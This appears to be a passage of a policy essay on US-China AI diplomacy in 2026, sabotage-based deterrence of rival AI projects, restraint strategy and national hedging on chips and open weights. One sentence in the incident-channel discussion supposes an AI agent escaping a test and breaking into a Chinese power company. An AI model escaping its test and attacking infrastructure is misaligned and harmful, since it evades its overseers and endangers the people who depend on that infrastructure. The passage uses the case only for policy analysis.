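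Presidents Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026. Their May summit in Beijing created a Board of Trade to discuss tariffs. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) attributes an agreement to communicate better about the risks of AI to that summit and the next one combined.

Trump promised very little on AI going into the second summit, in Washington in September. He said on 24 September that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Two days later the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents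 would count or what each side would have to report. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details.

An incident channel can be useful even if neither side trusts the other. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take this for an attack, and a quick explanation could stop them from retaliating. But it would help only if they answered the call and believed what they were told. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

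Trump and Xi's third meeting, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, lasted an hour. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he added that they had not discussed what this meant. He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI.

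The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement. He told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him saying that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

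These versions differ greatly in what they allow. If humans must take part in every military decision, an army cannot let AI choose targets by itself. If humans only have to launch major operations, an army could order an offensive and leave the rest to machines. The American campaign against Iran would have met the weaker standard even if nobody had checked any of the targets Maven suggested.

The official Chinese account, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is even vaguer. It says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions or guardrails. Xi may have agreed to more than his officials published, but China could later deny a promise that appears only in an American interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military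 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

| Agreement | What it commits them to | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Almost nothing, since launch procedures are secret |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | Whether officials meet and answer calls, but not whether they tell the truth |
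| Shenzhen, November 2026, by Bessent's account | Human involvement in at least major military actions | Very little, since approval happens inside secret networks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026, by Trump's account | "Minimum guardrails" | Nothing until the two sides define them |

A promise that nobody can check may still be worth making. Leaders have their own reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons, so neither government has much to gain by breaking the Lima promise. This resembles an assurance game, in which each side mainly needs to know that the other also wants to keep control. But the promise is weak evidence of restraint, because neither government has given up anything it clearly wanted. A pledge to keep humans in every targeting decision would be a better test, since it would slow down an army that could strike faster without them.

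Competition continued alongside the diplomacy. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued its rule against Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad. Bessent saw no contradiction, saying that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that staying ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His view has some support from the Cold War, when the missile treaties of the 1970s limited launchers but both sides kept adding warheads to each missile.

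Even with the chip rule, the agreements don't limit how many chips either country may have or how capable its models may become. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, which promised discussions of nuclear risks but set no timetable. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

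### Deterring rivals by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of restraint that does not depend on a treaty, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project. Each state expects this, so none makes the attempt. Sabotage would begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and could escalate to open attacks on power supplies or data centres.

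Hendrycks and his co-authors consider large AI projects easy to disrupt, so they think their proposal also describes a situation that already exists. They want governments to make that situation more stable by telling rivals in advance what they would respond to and how. They also want governments to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to allow some inspection, so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

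Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, so it still works if the response comes late. Sabotage has to work before the rival completes its bid for dominance. A state planning such a bid would therefore consider how likely its rivals are to notice, to act and to succeed. Suppose success is worth 10 to the state, a sabotaged attempt is worth −4, and not trying is worth 0. If each of the three chances is 90 per cent, the chance of being stopped is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. The attempt is then worth 10 × 0.27 − 4 × 0.73, which is slightly below zero, so the state holds back. If any one of the three chances falls to 70 per cent, the chance of being stopped falls to about 57 per cent and the attempt is worth about 2, so the state goes ahead.

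Critics doubt that rivals would notice a decisive advance in time. Satellites can find a data centre, but the advance might be a better algorithm, which a small team could keep secret. American laboratories already have models that they have not released. Defenders of the proposal reply that even a better algorithm would need a great deal of computing power to produce superintelligence, and that spies can get into companies with thousands of employees and ordinary office software. Their reply is plausible today, but would be less so if governments put their most advanced projects in secure military sites, as a state that expected sabotage would have good reason to do.

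The trigger for an attack is also hard to define. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI takes over AI research gradually, as Anthropic's estimates for Claude suggest, so a worried rival could not point to any particular share of the work as the start of an intelligence explosion. A rival that waited for certainty might act too late, but acting too early would mean attacking ordinary research.

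The usual reply is that deterrence has never needed exact thresholds. Nuclear powers have long promised to defend their "vital interests" without listing them, and the uncertainty makes rivals more careful. But a vague threshold works best when the forbidden act is unusual. Training more capable models is routine for several American and Chinese companies, so a vague threat would cover almost everything they do. Governments could choose a more visible threshold, such as training above a certain size without inspectors, but that would bring back the problems of verification.

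The greatest danger is escalation. An attack on a data centre might also shut down hospitals and banks that use the same machines. The data centre's owner might retaliate, or might read a small cyberattack as the start of a larger one. *Superintelligence Strategy* answers that governments can begin with limited, deniable sabotage, and that a world in which one state gains total dominance or loses control of its AI would be worse. Secret sabotage may avoid a public crisis, but it is in tension with the rest of the proposal, because a state that mistakes it for a software fault learns nothing about its rival's limits.

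Iran's nuclear programme is the closest precedent. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Iran did not go to war over it, which supports the claim that sabotage need not escalate. But Iran soon replaced the centrifuges. American and Israeli forces bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and were at war with it eight months later. The sabotage delayed the programme but did not end the dispute. Iran, unlike China, also could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

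Sabotage is a more believable deterrent against one enormous project than against the use of AI as a general-purpose technology. If a country gains its advantage over decades, as thousands of firms and military units each get a little better at using AI, its rivals have no single project to attack. The proposal might restrain a sudden bid for superintelligence, but most of the competition over AI would continue.

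### Restraint as a grand strategy

A state can also hold back because it thinks it is already safe. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen make this argument in *AI and Grand Strategy*, a 2026 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Grand strategy is a state's theory of how best to make itself secure. In American debates, "restraint" means a strategy of fewer alliances, fewer foreign wars and more reliance on trade and diplomacy.

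Lonergan and Jensen start from defensive realism. The United States has nuclear weapons and an unusually safe position, so China's progress in AI matters for American security only if the gap grows large enough to threaten the homeland, and they do not think it will. They also expect AI to matter especially for economic power, which suits a strategy that puts domestic growth ahead of military spending.

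They would have Washington invest in data, computing power, energy and supply chains, regulate AI companies lightly, and rely less on export controls and tariffs. It would also build partnerships with the countries that supply what America lacks. Their figures show how much America depends on imports, with China controlling 98 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal used in electronics. They think China's brief restrictions on critical minerals showed the risk of using trade as a weapon. AI might also allow a smaller army and a lower defence budget, if drones and software can replace some soldiers and intelligence officers.

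This restraint applies only to the use of force. Lonergan and Jensen say the United States should strive to lead the world in AI. A government that followed their advice would fight fewer wars but might build data centres even faster, so its rivals would see more competition over the technology. Light regulation would do nothing to reduce the risk of an accident. The essay mentions warnings from the AI-risk writers Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom that competition could end in catastrophe, but it does not explain how its own strategy would prevent this.

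Its claim that America is secure depends on nuclear deterrence surviving advances in AI. If Fearon is right that deterrence will survive, the United States can tolerate a strong China, much as it tolerated the Soviet biological weapons programme without restarting its own. If AI weakens deterrence, as Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, waiting to see how far China gets would be much more dangerous.

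Taiwan is a harder problem for the strategy. Lonergan and Jensen list it first among the places whose chip industries America cannot easily replace. Yet they also want looser alliances and fewer military commitments, and they do not say who would defend the island. An economic partnership with Taiwan would be worth little if China took control of its factories. The United States could build more factories at home before reducing its commitments, but this would take years, and China might act first.

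The war in Iran also casts doubt on the hope that AI will make the United States less inclined to fight. If a government can attack as quickly as the United States did with Maven's help, and with fewer of its own people at risk, it may be more tempted to go to war. Lonergan and Jensen acknowledge that military operations were increasing under Trump and warn against "another generation of endless wars". AI could make a smaller army possible, but politicians would still have to decide to use that army less often.

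The case against economic coercion has better support. The 2025 dispute between the United States and China over rare earths led to a truce after each government found that it could be hurt too. Even so, the Trump administration tightened its chip controls again in November 2026, while asking China to cooperate on AI risks.

Lonergan and Jensen concede that the politics of their strategy are difficult. Voters who want fewer foreign commitments often also want tariffs and less immigration, but AI companies need foreign chips, minerals, data and engineers. The companies will press for deregulation and access to world markets. In 2025 Amazon invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure and Google $85 billion, each more than most countries spend on defence. Firms with that much at stake may support staying out of wars, but they are unlikely to support a government that asks them to slow down.

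## How states hedge against an uncertain technology

Racing for AI wastes money if the technology disappoints, but holding back may leave a government unable to catch up if AI proves decisive. A government unsure which will happen can hedge, but it has to decide which risks are worth paying to reduce.

### Hedging against a rival and against the technology

In *Theorizing Hedging* (2026), the Malaysian political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik compares states to farmers and fund managers, who hedge when much is at stake and they cannot predict the outcome. He mostly studies states caught between competing great powers, such as Malaysia and Vietnam. In *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, he defines hedging as a search for insurance in which a state avoids taking sides, spreads its economic and military ties among many partners, and offsets its risks with opposing measures. For example,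 it might defer to a great power on one issue and defy it on another. A state that sides with one power against another is balancing instead, and one that submits to a rising or threatening power is bandwagoning.

Governments rarely admit to hedging. The word sounds two-faced, and Kuik points out that announcing a hedge would signal distrust of a great power and so increase the risk. In May 2025, for example, a Malaysian deputy minister said the country would run a national AI system on chips from China's Huawei. Her office withdrew the remarks within a day or so, after they drew attention in Washington.

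Great powers can hedge too. Tessman and Wolfe applied the idea to China's energy policy in 2011. According to *Hedging in the Middle East and China-US Competition*, they meant that a state makes sacrifices now to prepare for a later danger, for example by stockpiling something the leading power normally helps to provide. Tessman later applied the theory to every major or regional power except the leading one. Geeraerts and Salman (2016), in *Measuring Strategic Hedging Capability of Second-Tier States Under Unipolarity*, ranked China first among seven such powers, though their index measures a state's ability to hedge, not whether it does so.

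This theory leaves out the United States because it concerns hedging against a stronger state. But the United States also faces uncertainty about the technology. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI's effect on geopolitics will depend on how the technology develops, and that superintelligence could be three to five years away if performance keeps rising with scale. Nobody knows whether performance will keep rising. Hedging against a rival protects a state if, for example, another government cuts off its chips, while hedging against the technology protects it if AI turns out to be much more or much less powerful than it expected. The strongest state needs to hedge against the technology as much as any other state does, and has more resources to do so.

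In *Hedging as Risk Management*, Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) warn against using "hedging" too loosely. Some scholars say the United States and China hedge against each other because they trade while also arming. Haacke and Ciorciari reply that if any mixture of engagement and protection counts, almost every state is always hedging. They reserve the term for managing risks, meaning dangers that may never arise, and use "balancing" for the response to a definite threat.

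### The price of an option

Suppose a state could build a full AI capability now for 50. It could instead keep the option open by spending 10 now on engineers, sites and designs, and 60 more if AI proves decisive. If it does nothing and AI proves decisive, it loses 100. With p for the chance that AI proves decisive, the expected costs are:

| | Formula | p = 10% | p = 40% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
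| Build now | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Keep the option open | 10 + 60p | 16 | 34 | 58 |
| Do nothing | 100p | 10 | 40 | 80 |

The option is cheaper than doing nothing when 10 + 60p is less than 100p, or when p is above 25 per cent. It is cheaper than building now when 10 + 60p is less than 50, or when p is below two thirds. Between those values the option is the cheapest choice, even though a state that uses it pays 70 in total instead of 50. A very cautious government might still build at once to avoid any risk of paying more than 50.

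The example assumes that the state can build in time. Suppose each year of delay costs 5 if AI proves decisive, because a rival is ahead in the meantime. If building takes two years, the option costs 10 + 70p and is cheapest only when p is between 33 and 57 per cent. If building takes four years, the option costs 10 + 80p and is never cheaper than both alternatives. If faster progress raises the cost of each year of delay to 10, a two-year delay also removes the option's advantage.

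The state also has to notice in time that AI is proving decisive. If it has only a three-in-four chance of noticing in time, and otherwise loses the full 100, the option's expected cost is again 10 + 70p, even if building takes no time.

Waiting makes more sense for some parts of AI than for others. A ministry can sign up for a better model in a day, but the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took more than three years to bring its first Arizona factory into production. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR estimates, it will double more than ten times before a factory like that starts production. A state that thinks it may need its own chips has to start building well before it is sure it will need them.

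### China's limits on foreign chips

Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 and has since let in the more powerful H200 only in small numbers. In July 2026, Feng reported in *Game-changer?* that Beijing was about to allow limited purchases. Analysts told Feng that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" but still aimed for self-sufficiency. James put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of them for use outside the mainland.

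By early November, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны* (2026), hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting unused in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in. That number looks too high, since Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its latest quarter would have paid for fewer than 100,000. But even a smaller stock of idle chips is a sacrifice for an industry short of computing power, and under Tessman and Wolfe's theory we should expect hedging to involve visible sacrifices like this.

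Stockpiling works less well for chips than for oil, which keeps for decades, because a chip loses much of its value when the next generation comes out. To protect itself against an American chip ban, China needs factories that can make good chips and programmers who can use them. Both need customers, so Beijing has a reason to keep some orders away from Nvidia even while Nvidia's chips are better.

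Switching to Huawei's Ascend chips takes a lot of work because most AI software was written for Nvidia's. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training. Running a finished model is easier. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the Ascend 950 now handles substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek has also published the code, so other companies can switch with less work. This helps keep open the option of replacing Nvidia's chips. Meituan has gone further by training LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

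Keeping H200s outside the mainland reserved the home market for Chinese chipmakers, but this hedge left AI companies dependent on data centres abroad. The American rule of November 2026 then restricted those data centres. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres around the world, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent also warned of delays, and that China is now pushing harder for self-reliance.

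China's emphasis on applications, which the AI Plus plan made official, offers some protection against uncertainty about the technology. If progress at the frontier stalls, a country that has put today's models into its factories and hospitals will have gained the most. If progress speeds up, China will be some months behind in models but will have many firms ready to use better ones. It would suffer most if a small lead at the frontier proved decisive, and its limits on imported chips increase that risk.

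### Open weights as a national strategy

A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights can win users abroad without needing the computing power to serve them. Those users then have less reason to depend on American companies, but the developer gives up some revenue and control.

A country that is slightly behind loses less by publishing its models' weights. When Moonshot publishes Kimi, American laboratories learn little, since they already have better models. If Anthropic published Claude Fable 5.2, China would immediately catch up by about three months, and Anthropic could no longer screen the use of the model's hacking abilities. This helps explain why the best open-weight models are Chinese. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish, and they do not always do so. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed.

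China's release of open-weight models is more of a bet than a hedge. It succeeds if AI spreads like earlier general-purpose technologies and the country with the most users gains most, but it would be a mistake if a model turned out to be decisive, because China would have given that model to everyone.

The United States has bet mainly on closed models, so its support for open ones is closer to a hedge. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, partly because they could become global standards. The next month, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to a fully open family of models for scientists. This is about $30 million a year, roughly a ten-thousandth of the $320 billion that four American technology companies were spending on AI in 2025. Private firms contribute much more. Amazon pitched Ergo as an American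 alternative to Chinese models, although it still trails Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Planning for eight futures

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman propose a way for the United States to plan without settling on one forecast. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the chip controls began, and Feldman has built AI systems for the US government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning that it is uneven and stops improving for a while. They also ask whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each question make eight worlds:

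| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence, hard to copy** | Consider a new Manhattan Project, the tightest possible export controls and a fragile deal on restraint | The United States leads alone and can slow down for safety |
| **Superintelligence, easy to copy** | Race defensively and strengthen cyber and biological defences | A brief lead, with a stronger case for holding back |
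| **Bounded AI, hard to copy** | A long contest in research and adoption, in which export controls still help | A comfortable lead, with time for safety and useful applications |
| **Bounded AI, easy to copy** | A race to spread systems abroad, with safe models published or widely licensed | AI resembles many earlier technologies, and open models probably dominate |

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to pick the world they think most likely and make policy for it, then check how each policy would do in the most dangerous worlds. They prefer policies that work in several worlds or that a government can reverse. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that another world was becoming more likely.

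The best policy for the most likely scenario may be a bad choice overall. Suppose officials think there is a 60 per cent chance that AI is bounded and a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence. Putting everything into adoption is worth 10 to the country if AI is bounded and −20 if superintelligence arrives. Putting everything into the frontier is worth 2 if AI is bounded and 10 if superintelligence arrives, while a mixture is worth 8 and 4 respectively. On average, adoption alone is worth −2, the frontier alone 5.2 and the mixture 6.4, so the mixture is the best choice overall even though it is not the best policy in either scenario.

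The method is sensible, but the eight worlds are less separate than they appear in the table. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reaches superintelligence, so the worlds in which China stays out of such a race might not last. American policy also affects how hard copying is. Reversibility is also hard to judge, because Washington can lift an export control in a day but cannot undo the investment in Chinese chips that the control encouraged.

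The US government has swung between two policies on chip sales, with little sign that it was deliberately combining them as a hedge. The clearest American hedge is against a war or blockade that would cut off chips from Taiwan. The government has subsidised chip factories at home since the CHIPS Act of 2022, and the subsidies also bring jobs. In 2025 the head of AMD said that chips from TSMC's Arizona factory cost between 5 and 20 per cent more than those from Taiwan. Buyers who pay the extra are insuring themselves against a loss of supply from Taiwan.

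### How middle powers manage dependence

Most other countries will depend on American or Chinese AI whatever they do. *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Ahmed and Chorev, 2026) describes a growing view that deep interdependence is a weakness, though few countries can realistically avoid it. They can still choose whom to depend on, and for what. *Southeast Asian Responses to U.S.-China Tech Competition* (Kuik, 2024) found that Vietnam, and to some extent Singapore, excluded Chinese companies from their 5G networks but kept working with China in other areas. Indonesia and Malaysia hedged less heavily. A government could treat AI the same way, using American models in its ministries and Chinese open-weight models in its universities.

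The great powers can make hedging harder. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Kuik counts the United Arab Emirates among the states that hedge, but here it gave up some of that freedom in return for access to American technology. The American rule of November 2026 puts similar pressure on data centres in Malaysia and Singapore. Fulcrum's *US China AI competition Southeast Asia will need to strike a balance* warns that too much pressure could push countries in the region towards Chinese AI.

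The loss of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 exposed a weakness in the common hedge of using more than one American supplier. A European bank that used both Anthropic and OpenAI was protected if one company failed, but not if Washington restricted both. A downloaded open-weight model offers better protection, but the bank would need its own computers and would have to accept a weaker model. Most users could cope with losing Fable for 19 days. The damage to trust was greater, and Sakana soon used it in its advertising.

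Some governments want national models, often called sovereign AI. In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to build them, planning to drop the weakest in stages. In January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver, whose model had reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen. South Korea also arranged to buy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. A Korean model running on Nvidia chips protects the country if an American company withdraws its model, but offers less protection if Washington blocks chip sales.

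Countries can share the cost of training a model. Suppose training a good one costs 60, and each country would lose 20 if it were cut off from foreign models. If the chance of that is 25 per cent, each country's expected loss is 5, so none would train a model alone. If 15 countries split the cost, each pays 4, which is less than the expected loss. They can easily share the model by copying it, but computing power is harder to share because an order like the one in June would leave them all short at once. The EU, which already buys supercomputers jointly with its member states, proposed €20 billion in 2025 for up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. These would ease the shortage, but Europe would probably have to buy most of the chips from American companies.

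### Whether the great powers are hedging

In April 2025, RAND judged that no major power was hedging against AI, partly because of China's long record of investment and the prominent positions that the Trump administration had given to large AI investors. Both countries have since paid to protect themselves against losing access to chips, which is consistent with RAND's judgement. China limits H200 imports because it expects to need a great deal of AI and fears that the United States will cut off the chips. The limits protect China against a rival while increasing its bet on AI.

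One way to distinguish a state's hedges from ordinary competition is to identify what it would stop doing if it were certain of its main forecast.

| Policy | If the state were certain that | It would probably | So the policy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| China limits H200 imports | The United States would always sell chips | Import far more, while still supporting Huawei | Largely a hedge against a rival |
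| China encourages open weights | AI would spread gradually | Continue | Mostly competition |
| The United States subsidises chip factories | Taiwan was safe | Spend less | Partly a hedge against losing supply |
| The United States backs open models | Closed models would win most users | Spend less | A small hedge against the technology |
| South Korea trains its own models | It would never lose access to foreign ones | Spend much less | Largely a hedge against dependence |
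| American companies build giant data centres | AI would be decisive | Build more | A bet |

The test relies on guesses about what governments would do, and most policies have several motives, but it still helps distinguish insurance from a bet that officials merely describe as cautious.

By this test, RAND's judgement about the technology itself has held up fairly well. Since April 2025, the American economy has become more exposed to a fall in AI investment, and Washington has done little to prepare for one. China has shown slightly more caution. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and that November government planners warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots. These warnings were meant to prevent waste, and China's national commitment to AI did not change.

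Armed forces have some protection if AI proves less important in war than its supporters expect, though mostly they did not plan it. Both great powers still spend heavily on ordinary weapons, and RAND pointed out that artillery was still deadlier than small drones in Ukraine. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, a little over 1 per cent of the total. Much of the rest pays for soldiers, ships and aircraft that the United States would have wanted anyway and that would still be useful if AI mattered less.
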